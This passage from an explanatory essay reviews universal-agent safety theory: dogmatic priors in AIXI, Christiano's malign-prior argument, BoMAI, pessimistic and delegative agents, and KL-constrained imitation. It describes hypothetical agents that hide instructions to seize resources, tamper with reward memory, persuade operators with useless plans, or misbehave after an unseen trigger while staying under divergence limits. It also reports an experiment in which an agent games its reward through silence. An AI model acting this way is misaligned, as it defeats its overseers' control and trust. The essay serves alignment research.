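For prediction, the choice of computer matters much less. Switching computers changes complexities by at most a constant, so it adds only a limited number of wrong predictions on any computable sequence. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) reports the related reply that different Solomonoff priors converge as data accumulate. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that AIXI has no such guarantee. An agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, whereas a predictor sees the next symbol whatever it guessed.

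### How a dogmatic prior works

Leike and Hutter start with any universal mixture $\xi$ and any computable policy $\pi$, however foolish. They then define an environment $\nu$ with two rules:

- While the agent does what $\pi$ prescribes, $\nu$ produces percepts with the same probabilities as $\xi$.
- Once the agent does anything else, $\nu$ gives a reward of 0 forever.

For a small number $\varepsilon$, they combine the two into a new belief:

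$$\xi' = \tfrac12\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi.$$

The mixture is still universal because $\xi$ gives every environment in the class some weight. $\nu$ and $\xi$ assign the same probability to everything the agent perceives while it follows $\pi$, so that experience never changes their relative weights. After rescaling, the weights stay at $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ for $\nu$ and $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$ for $\xi$.

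Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the discount weights are scaled so that values do too. Departing from $\pi$ has value 0 under $\nu$ and at most 1 under $\xi$, so its expected value is at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, which is less than $\varepsilon$. Following $\pi$ has the same value under $\nu$ and $\xi$. If that value is above $\varepsilon$, the only optimal action is the one $\pi$ prescribes. The agent then never tests the threat of lasting zero reward, because it expects less reward from departing from $\pi$ than from following it. Leike and Hutter call $\xi'$ a dogmatic prior.

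The proof relies on $\xi$ being in the class of environments. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adapts the proof to classes that do not contain their own mixture. It adds a copy of each environment that behaves identically while the agent follows $\pi$ but punishes any departure, and the new prior gives each copy much more weight than the original environment.

An agent with a finite lifetime of $m$ cycles can even have a prior that makes every policy optimal, whatever the agent is supposed to value. Leike and Hutter construct a computer that reads the first $m$ bits of every program as a key and reverses the agent's choice between two actions wherever the key contains a 1. Every key is equally likely, so the agent expects the same percepts whatever it does.

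### One reward function, opposite conduct

Suppose a robot can either stay in its charging dock or go out and help Ruth. Its owner's reward function makes a life in the dock worth 0.2 and a life of helping worth 0.8, and the ordinary mixture $\xi$ predicts both correctly. The designer of a second robot uses the same reward function but a prior that is dogmatic about staying in the dock, with $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The second robot gives $\nu$ a weight of 10/11 and $\xi$ a weight of 1/11, so

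$$V(\text{help}) = \tfrac{10}{11}\cdot 0 + \tfrac{1}{11}\cdot 0.8 \approx 0.073.$$

| Prior | Value of staying in the dock | Value of helping | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.2 | 0.8 | Helps Ruth |
| Dogmatic | 0.2 | 0.073 | Stays in the dock |

After ten years in the dock, the second robot still gives $\nu$ ten times as much weight as $\xi$. A single reward outside would refute $\nu$, but the robot thinks it would probably lose every future reward by going out. The owner can get it to leave by reducing the rewards it receives in the dock. The robot leaves once it expects less than about 0.073 from staying, but with $\varepsilon = 0.001$ this threshold falls to about 0.0008.

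The theorem shows that such priors exist, but not that an ordinary programming language produces one. In most languages, the hypothesis that leaving the dock leads to 0 forever has a counterpart of about the same length in which leaving leads to 1 forever. The agent's experience in the dock doesn't favor either hypothesis, so the two should roughly offset each other. Leike and Hutter describe the harmful choices of computer as "unlucky or adversarial". Still, designers can't assume that AIXI will eventually correct every bias in its prior.

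### What becomes of AIXI's optimality

Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. He proved a similar result for prediction in *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet*. But Leike and Hutter show that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments.

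No rival policy beats a robot that throws every letter in the bin. After some history, any rival chooses a different action from the robot. A computable environment can reproduce that history, then give a reward of 1 forever for the robot's choice and 0 forever for any other, so the rival does worse there. The argument works even for incomputable policies, because the environment needs to contain only one of the policy's actions.

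The other standard claim for AIXI, that it has the highest Legg-Hutter intelligence, holds only if the measure uses the same universal mixture as the agent. Suppose the measure's mixture gives 0.99 of its weight to one environment, in which AIXI's first action leads to reward 0 forever and every other first action leads to reward 1 forever. AIXI then scores at most 0.01, while any policy that begins differently scores at least 0.99. If the measure uses a suitable dogmatic prior, a policy of doing nothing can score as close as we like to the maximum. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence that depends on the choice of universal computer.

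### Can a designer find a natural machine?

An obvious reply is to use a computer without such odd features. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to identify natural machines by how easily they simulate one another. He looked for a stable distribution over machines, based on the lengths of the programs that translate between them, but no such distribution exists.

A designer could instead require short translations in both directions between the chosen machine and a reference machine. This excludes the scrambling computer for a long-lived agent, since Leike and Hutter's bound on translating ordinary programs for it is $m$ bits. It does much less to prevent dogmatism, because the corresponding bound for a dogmatic machine is $-\log_2\varepsilon$ bits, rounded up, which is only 4 bits for $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The translation in the other direction has to describe the policy $\pi$, but a policy like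 "stay in the dock" has a short description. Leike and Hutter also object that the requirement only moves the problem to the choice of reference machine.

Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, propose a different requirement. They let rewards range from −1 to 1, so that an environment can punish. The dual $\bar\mu$ of an environment $\mu$ reverses the sign of every reward. The dual $\bar\pi$ of an agent $\pi$ behaves as $\pi$ would if it mistook rewards for punishments and punishments for rewards. It follows that

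$$V^{\bar\pi}_{\bar\mu} = -V^{\pi}_{\mu}.$$

A machine is symmetric if every computable environment is as complex as its dual. Alexander and Hutter show how to make any machine symmetric, given a suitable way of encoding histories, by requiring every program to begin with a keyword that sets whether positive numbers stand for rewards or punishments. On a symmetric machine, $\Upsilon(\bar\pi) = -\Upsilon(\pi)$, so an agent that ignores rewards, and is therefore its own dual, has an intelligence of exactly 0. For example, if an agent that always presses the same button earns 0.3 in some environment, it loses 0.3 in the dual, which has the same weight. On an asymmetric machine, one very short program that gives every agent a total reward of 1 could make all their scores positive.

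Symmetry removes this bias but not dogmatism. Suppose a symmetric machine gives most of its weight to two environments. In one, staying in the dock earns a robot small rewards and leaving brings punishment forever. In the other, its dual, rewards and punishments are swapped. The robot's first reward in the dock rules out the dual, so the robot stays there because it expects leaving to bring punishment forever.

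### When the sign of reward is a convention

An agent with a negative score reliably collects punishments. It performs terribly, but this takes as much skill as collecting rewards, just as getting every answer wrong on a true-or-false test takes as much knowledge as getting every answer right. Alexander and Hutter therefore consider the absolute value $|\Upsilon(\pi)|$ as valid a measure as the signed score, which measures performance. The absolute value measures how well the agent pushes rewards to either extreme.

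Alexander and Hutter point out that treating positive numbers as good is only a convention, and that a theory of reinforcement learning with the opposite convention would be just as valid. A designer who knew that an agent's score was negative could reverse the signs of its rewards and get a useful agent. But finding the sign may be impossible. They describe a symmetric machine for which no program can determine the sign of every agent's score, even if the program is allowed to fail on agents that score exactly 0. They leave open whether any symmetric machine avoids this problem.

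A high $|\Upsilon|$ is evidence that an agent is capable, but not that it pursues what its designer calls reward. Ruth's choices raised a similar problem, because they were consistent with both a goal and its opposite.

### More exploration and weaker standards

Leike and Hutter trace AIXI's dependence on its prior to a lack of exploration. An agent that discounts future rewards has to start collecting them before it has learned much, and so it keeps whatever biases it started with. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp, a version of the Bayesian agent with additional exploration, overcomes this in one sense. If $V^*_k$ is the best value available after the first $k-1$ cycles and $V^\pi_k$ is the value of the agent's policy, then in every environment in the class

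$$\frac1t\sum_{k=1}^{t}\big(V^*_k - V^\pi_k\big) \to 0,$$

whichever universal computer the designer chose. This standard is called weak asymptotic optimality. The strong version requires the gap itself to shrink to zero, not just its average, and no agent can achieve that in all computable environments.

BayesExp would eventually leave the dock and discover that helping Ruth earns more. It would also try actions that it believes are very likely to be disastrous. If the robot explores the stairs, falls and breaks permanently, its value is 0 from then on, but so is the best available value. There is no longer a gap between the two, so the robot still meets the standard. A designer who cares about what happens while the robot learns needs a stricter standard, and Leike and Hutter leave open what it should be.

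A Bayesian agent can do without this extra exploration if it can observe the complete state of its world, can always recover from its mistakes, and looks further and further ahead as it ages. In such environments, the optimal Bayesian policy achieves even the strong standard. AIXI still learns what its own policy is worth. The dogmatic robot is therefore right that life in the dock is worth 0.2, but it never learns that helping Ruth is worth more.

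### Could a hypothesis try to influence the agent?

Kosoy's PreDCA discards hypotheses in which a hostile agent is simulating the AI's surroundings. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has argued that such hypotheses may have a large share of the universal prior's weight, even without a bad choice of prior.

Some short programs simulate universes with simple laws, and intelligent beings may evolve in some of them. These beings might work out that agents elsewhere use the universal prior to make important decisions. They could then try to match their program's output to what such an agent perceives, so that the program keeps its weight in the agent's predictions. At a crucial moment, they would change the output. For example, they might make the program predict a catastrophe if a robot posts a letter, because they don't want the letter posted.

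For this to work, the simulators' program must not be much longer than a true description of the robot's world. Cole Wyeth, in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), explains why the simulators' program might even be shorter. A program that truly describes the robot's world has to specify the laws of our universe and the location of the robot's camera. The universal prior doesn't assume that its data come from a device that makes predictions, so this program needs bits to distinguish the camera from, say, a point inside a star. Simulators would care only about important decision-makers, so they would have considerably fewer candidates to choose from.

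Nobody knows the real numbers, but suppose each program needs 300 bits to pick out our laws, and the honest one needs another 150 to locate the camera. If the simulators' own laws take 100 bits and they can locate the camera with 40, their program is 10 bits shorter and starts with about a thousand times as much weight. If their laws take 120 bits, the honest program is 10 bits shorter and has that advantage instead.

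Wyeth lists several assumptions that the argument also needs. The simulators' universe must have simple laws, and intelligent life must evolve there fairly early, because specifying a very late time takes extra bits. Its inhabitants must have a great deal of computing power and care strongly about influencing other universes. They may also have to coordinate with rival simulators whose behaviour they cannot compute. Our own universe must be computable and preferably simple, and the people or machines in it must be able to reason about the simulators.

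One objection is that the inhabitants don't know what to change, because nothing in their universe shows which events their program prints or how it encodes them. Christiano answers that they can study the simplest ways of reading data out of their universe and try to control many of these at once. They would succeed in only a small fraction of cases, but he thinks an honest program that happens to record one particular camera is rarer still.

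Another doubt comes from Wyeth, who argues that the agent should eventually learn from experience that it is not in this kind of simulation, though perhaps only after many years. Each time an important moment passes without interference, programs that predicted interference at that moment lose their weight, and moments simple enough to single out with a short description become rarer. Wei Dai, whom Wyeth quotes, replies that simulators could keep restarting their simulations from the latest true history, which would keep their total weight from falling.

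The forum post *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* holds that a more general argument works without the universal prior. If so, choosing a different universal computer would not remove the problem. Wyeth guesses that the universal prior probably isn't malign in practice. He adds that any real robot would have to use an approximation, to which the argument may or may not apply.

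## What can be guaranteed when the specification is imperfect?

Every way of giving a universal agent its values leaves room for error, whether in the reward, in the agent's reading of the evidence or in its prior. Some researchers accept this and let the agent pursue a flawed goal, but try to limit the damage by restricting how far ahead it plans, making it cautious about what it doesn't know, or having it hand difficult decisions to a person.

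### Rewards that end with the episode

Cohen and colleagues argued in a 2021 paper that AIXI has a reason to seize control of its reward because it would benefit for the rest of its life. They also designed an agent without that reason, called BoMAI ("boxed myopic artificial intelligence"). BoMAI operates over a series of fixed-length episodes and chooses its actions only for the reward they bring in the current episode. It runs in a sealed room with a human operator, and opening the door ends the episode.

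Suppose the operator asks for a plan to improve Ruth's health. BoMAI could hide instructions in the plan that would give it control of a bank account. But nobody can carry out those instructions until the operator leaves. By then the operator has given all the rewards BoMAI was trying to earn, so money or influence gained later can't increase them.

The same restriction makes BoMAI indifferent to whether the plan works. If a sound plan has a 70 per cent chance of convincing the operator and a useless one has an 80 per cent chance, BoMAI writes the useless one. Cohen and colleagues consider this a failure that people can survive and correct. For example, the operator could use the next episode to ask for the best argument against the plan.

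BoMAI could still come to believe a version of the signal hypothesis in which its reward is whatever number the computer's memory contains after the episode. It would then expect to gain by tricking the operator into having the memory altered later.

Cohen and colleagues deal with this by using a prior that penalizes memory use. A model that includes such tampering needs memory to track events outside the room during the episode. A model in which the reward is simply the number the operator enters can keep the outside world fixed until the door opens. The prior multiplies a model's weight by a factor $\lambda$ below 1 for each extra cell of memory it uses during an episode. With $\lambda = 1/2$, twenty extra cells reduce the weight by a factor of about a million.

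A model is benign if its rewards don't depend on anything that the episode's actions cause outside the room. The theorem is that as $\lambda$ approaches 0, the probability that BoMAI eventually plans only with benign models approaches 1. This is what "asymptotically unambitious" means. The theorem relies on the assumption that every accurate model that isn't benign needs more memory than the true one.

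To test this assumption, Cohen and colleagues took ten simulated control tasks and found, for each, the smallest neural network that performed above the median on a public leaderboard. For tasks with two to four state variables, these networks had layers of 8 to 24 units. For two tasks with 24 variables, they had layers of 400 and 1,600 units. Cohen and colleagues call the evidence preliminary. They compared unrelated tasks, whereas the assumption concerns a room with and without its surroundings.

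BoMAI explores by letting a human mentor choose the actions for a whole episode. The probability of this is proportional to the information the agent expects to gain. Since its uncertainty is finite at the start, there is only so much to learn. If $p_i$ is the probability that the mentor takes over episode $i$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i p_i^2\Big] \;\leq\; \frac{\eta\,\mathrm{Ent}(w)}{w(\pi^h)\,w(\mu)},$$

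where $\eta$ is a constant the designer chooses, $\mathrm{Ent}(w)$ is the entropy of the prior, and $w(\pi^h)$ and $w(\mu)$ are the prior weights of the mentor's true policy and the true environment. In the limit, BoMAI earns at least as much reward per episode as the mentor would. But a harsher memory penalty reduces $w(\mu)$ and so weakens this bound, which means that the designer may pay for more safety with more of the mentor's time.

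### Planning for the worst plausible case

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent that keeps its long-term goals but distrusts its own models. At each step, it collects its most probable models until their total weight exceeds a fraction $\beta$, which the designer chooses. It then follows the policy that does best in the worst of them:

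$$\arg\max_\pi \; \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}^\beta_t} V^\pi_\nu.$$

Suppose a robot has three models of the tablets in Ruth's cupboard. The tablets are vitamin C in the first model, which has weight 0.7, poison in the second, which has weight 0.27, and vitamin D in the third, which has weight 0.03. Giving her the tablets is worth 0.9 if they are vitamins and 0 if they are poison. Leaving them in the cupboard is worth 0.6. A robot that maximises expected value gives her the tablets, because $0.73 \times 0.9 \approx 0.66$, which is more than 0.6. With $\beta = 0.95$, the pessimistic robot has to consider the poison model, so it leaves them in the cupboard. With $\beta = 0.6$, it would consider only the first model and give her the tablets.

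Such an agent would rarely try anything new, so it sometimes defers to a mentor. It draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs, and uses them to estimate how well the mentor would do. If that estimate exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the action. The agent also defers whenever every plan has a worst-case value of 0. Suppose the robot thinks there is an even chance that the mentor would give Ruth the tablets, and the margin is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2. It then defers about 5 per cent of the time.

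The main safety result concerns events that have never happened. Let $E$ be such an event, for example the robot locking Ruth in her room. Let $\mu_E$ be a model that matches the true environment $\mu$ until $E$ happens and then predicts a reward of 0 forever. Leike and Hutter built their dogmatic prior from the same kind of model, but here it protects Ruth. Experience can't refute $\mu_E$ before $E$ happens, so its weight stays in a fixed ratio to that of $\mu$. If $\beta$ is close enough to 1, $\mu_E$ remains among the models the agent considers, and any plan to cause $E$ immediately has a worst-case value of 0. The agent chooses another plan or asks the mentor. Cohen and Hutter prove that

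$$\Pr[\text{the agent never causes } E \text{ for the first time}] \;\geq\; 1 - \frac{1-\beta}{w(\mu_E)}.$$

The designer doesn't have to define $E$ or even think of it. The result also covers tampering with the reward, as long as nobody has done it before. But the agent must be able to compute from its history and next action whether $E$ is happening, within time and memory limits that the designer sets by choosing the models.

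The required pessimism can be extreme. If $w(\mu_E)$ is $2^{-20}$, a 99 per cent guarantee requires $\beta$ to be within about $10^{-8}$ of 1, and a model of the real world would probably have far less weight than that. Cohen and Hutter suggest a long initial period in which the mentor takes every action, so that the true model gains weight before the agent acts alone.

They also prove that in the limit the agent earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, and that the probability of asking falls to zero. But the agent may still behave differently from the mentor. In their example, heads earns 1, tails earns 0.5, and the mentor decides by tossing a fair coin. Whatever the value of $\beta$, the agent chooses heads more than half the time in the long run. This is an improvement if the reward is right. If the designer gave heads the higher reward by mistake, the agent comes to favour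 the wrong action, and the safety theorem doesn't prevent this because choosing heads has a precedent.

### Delegating to an adviser

Cohen and Hutter do not say how quickly the agent catches up with its mentor. In general environments, traps like Hutter's "hell" make it impossible to bound an agent's regret. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, obtains a finite bound by making stronger assumptions about the adviser and allowing a narrower range of environments. Her adviser never takes an action that destroys long-term value, and takes the best long-term action with probability above some minimum $\epsilon$.

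The agent starts with a list of hypotheses, each describing both the world and the adviser, and discards those that become too improbable. It regularly draws one hypothesis at random and for a while follows the policy that is best under that hypothesis. It takes an action itself only if every remaining hypothesis gives the adviser some chance of taking that action. Otherwise it lets the adviser choose. The adviser avoids traps, so any action the adviser might take is safe.

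With a discount factor of $\gamma$, the bound on the agent's average regret shrinks in proportion to $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$, and the number of delegations grows roughly as $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$. If the agent's horizon is 10,000 times longer, the bound therefore falls to a tenth, and the agent makes about ten times as many delegations in total.

The proof applies only when there are finitely many hypotheses, states and actions, and the agent can observe its current state. With $N$ hypotheses, the regret bound grows slightly faster than $N^{3/2}$, so it gives no guarantee for a universal agent, which has infinitely many hypotheses.

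### Imitating a person

A designer who can't state a goal could instead have the agent copy someone. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, study an imitator that learns from a demonstrator in a world that never restarts. Earlier theory had assumed repeated episodes, which doesn't suit an agent that can't start over after a mistake, such as a driver who crashes their only car.

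The imitator keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator and takes each action with the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. Suppose one model assigns probability 0.7 to Ruth's nurse offering her fruit and 0.3 to the nurse offering her cake, and another assigns 0.5 to each. The imitator offers fruit with probability 0.5 and cake with probability 0.3. With the remaining probability of 0.2, it asks the nurse.

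A parameter $\alpha$ sets how improbable a model has to be before the imitator ignores it. If $\alpha$ is below $\delta$ times the prior weight of the true model, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the imitator never ignores the true model. In that case, the imitator is never more likely than the nurse to choose a given action on its own. Cohen and colleagues use this to derive an upper limit on the probability of any event that would have been unlikely with the nurse in charge, without anyone having to specify which events are dangerous.

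In a simulation of the method, a travel agent recommends restaurants to three fussy clients, choosing features such as a Michelin star according to each client's tastes. A client quits if the recommendations clearly stop matching those tastes. The imitator starts with about half a million models. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked for help about 487 times on average, or for roughly 4 per cent of the recommendations, and no client quit. The imitator's models included the true one from the start, so the simulation doesn't test what happens when the true model is missing.

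The imitator might have to ask many more questions in other cases. A reader of the forum post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, which announced the paper, described one such case. In a simplified version, there are a thousand equally likely models, and each false model is right until a different moment, when it recommends something catastrophic. The imitator has to ask a question at each of these moments, and each answer rules out only one model. The number of questions therefore grows in proportion to 1 divided by the true model's prior weight.

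One of the paper's authors replied that most false models make mistakes early, so each answer should at first remove a large share of them. The remaining worry is the hostile simulators that Christiano describes, since they would deliberately wait before making mistakes. Another reader sketched a method that needs roughly $\log(1/\varepsilon) + \varepsilon/\delta$ questions, where $\varepsilon$ is an upper limit on the hostile models' total weight and $\delta$ is now a lower limit on the weight of the truth. The value of $\varepsilon/\delta$ is unknown, but the first reader thought it might well be $2^{100}$ or more.

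### Staying close to an imitator

An imitator can't do better than the person it copies. Developers of language models therefore often start with a model trained to predict human text, then train it to maximise a reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. They usually measure this distance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average amount of evidence an observer would get that the new model is acting rather than the original. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that this approach can fail if the original model is a Bayesian imitator.

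Part of the trouble is that an agent can be close to an imitator, and the imitated person can be close to the imitator, without the agent being close to the person. Suppose a nurse never gives Ruth expired tablets, but the imitator assigns this a probability of 0.001. An agent that gives her expired tablets with the same probability has a divergence of 0 from the imitator, and the nurse's divergence from the imitator is only about 0.0014 bits. But the agent's divergence from the nurse is infinite, because the agent sometimes gives Ruth expired tablets and the nurse never does.

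The main theorem shows that an agent can exploit such small probabilities to obtain almost the maximum reward. Take any program that predicts the nurse, and add the instruction "after event $E$, do whatever earns nearly the most reward". If $E$ has never happened, the altered program fits all the data as well as the original. Its weight is smaller only because it is longer. The extra length in bits is at most

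$$\Delta = d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v\xi),$$

where $d$ is a small constant, $U$ is the agent's utility function, and $v\xi$ is the target value $v$ multiplied by the probability that the imitator gave to the history so far. Programs of this kind together have at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the imitator's weight. An agent that waits for $E$ and then pursues reward therefore diverges from the imitator by at most about $\Delta$ bits over its whole life.

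Simplicity matters because "maximise the sum of rewards" is a short instruction. A limit on divergence could exclude a more complicated way of misbehaving, which would need many more bits. If $\Delta$ is 30 and the agent takes a million actions after the switch, it diverges by an average of 0.00003 bits per action, which a designer checking individual actions could easily miss.

More data about the nurse barely helps. It makes $E$ harder to describe, because the simplest events will already have happened, but the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't happened yet grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. A different measure of distance wouldn't necessarily help either. With total variation distance, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximise the flawed reward, even if the imitation is perfect.

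Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in a real language model. They used Mixtral, an openly available model, to play a student, and trained an agent to play the teacher. Another program scored how positive the student's replies were, and the agent was rewarded according to that score. The agent also had to stay close to Mixtral's own policy, with its total divergence limited to 10 or 20 nats per conversation (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

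With the larger budget, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply earned a neutral score of 0.5. The agent used much of its budget early to establish the silence and needed little more to maintain it. With the smaller budget, it established the silence only some of the time. GPT-3.5 chose the untrained teacher's transcripts over the larger-budget agent's in about 89 per cent of comparisons, and over the smaller-budget agent's in about 85 per cent.

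A budget of 10 nats is enough for an agent to routinely produce a pattern that Mixtral produces in one conversation in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly answer a student with silence. The experiment supports the claim that an agent can, within a small budget, steer an imitator into simple behaviour that people would hardly ever show. It doesn't test the whole theorem, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to maximising reward, and Mixtral isn't a Bayesian imitator.

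Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the Bayesian imitator with the cautious one that asks for help. If the true model is in the cautious imitator's set, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the nurse does. An agent therefore diverges from the imitator at least as much as it diverges from the nurse, so limiting its divergence from the imitator also limits its divergence from the nurse. Sometimes no action may fit the limit, and the agent then has to ask for help. Cohen and colleagues had no practical way to build such an imitator, and they were reluctant to recommend a collection of ordinary models as a substitute where mistakes could be catastrophic.

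### What the guarantees depend on

| Agent | What the designer must supply | What the theorems guarantee | What the agent gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodic (BoMAI) | A reward, isolation, a memory penalty and a mentor | Eventually no reason to influence the outside world, and at least the mentor's reward in the limit | Goals beyond the present episode |
| Pessimistic | A reward, a level of pessimism and a mentor | Probably never the first to cause a given new event, and at least the mentor's reward in the limit | Plans that any plausible model condemns |
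| Delegative | A reward, a finite list of hypotheses and an adviser who avoids traps | A finite bound on regret and on delegations | Some reward while learning |
| Cautious imitator | A demonstrator and a set of models | Events unlikely under the demonstrator stay unlikely | Any improvement on the demonstrator |
| Reward maximiser kept close to a cautious imitator | A reward, a demonstrator and a divergence limit | Divergence from the demonstrator within the limit | High rewards that need very different behaviour |

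All five results need the truth to be among the agent's hypotheses, and most of the bounds get worse as its prior weight falls. A universal prior includes the truth if the world and the mentor are computable, but may give it so little weight that the bounds are of little practical use. This seems to me the most serious objection, because it affects even the theorems that hold from the first step.

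The mentor also has to be good enough. Kosoy's adviser must never make an irreversible mistake. Cohen and Hutter's theorem exempts anything the mentor has already done, so once the mentor has given Ruth the wrong tablets, the theorem no longer rules out the agent doing the same. A designer could apply the theorem to Ruth being given the wrong tablets a second time, but that event takes longer to describe, so ruling it out probably requires a more pessimistic agent. However, Cohen and Hutter point out that people may avoid causing a disaster themselves even if they wouldn't recognise a plan that leads to one. Asking the mentor can itself be dangerous if the agent has to wait for an answer. A participant in the forum discussion worried that many systems might stop to ask at the same moment.

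Some of the guarantees hold only in the limit. The safety results for the pessimistic agent and the cautious imitator apply throughout their lifetimes, but BoMAI is proven only to become unambitious eventually, with no bound on when. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that BoMAI will soon learn that opening the door ends its rewards, well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there.

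An agent can also match the mentor's reward without behaving like the mentor. If Ruth's mentor posts her letters and earns a reward of 0.8 for a tidy house, a robot that throws the letters away and earns 0.81 satisfies the performance theorems. Everitt and Hutter's misalignment bound applies to any robot, including this one. The pessimistic agent's safety theorem might have ruled out throwing away the first letter, but it wouldn't rule out throwing away a second if someone had already thrown one away.
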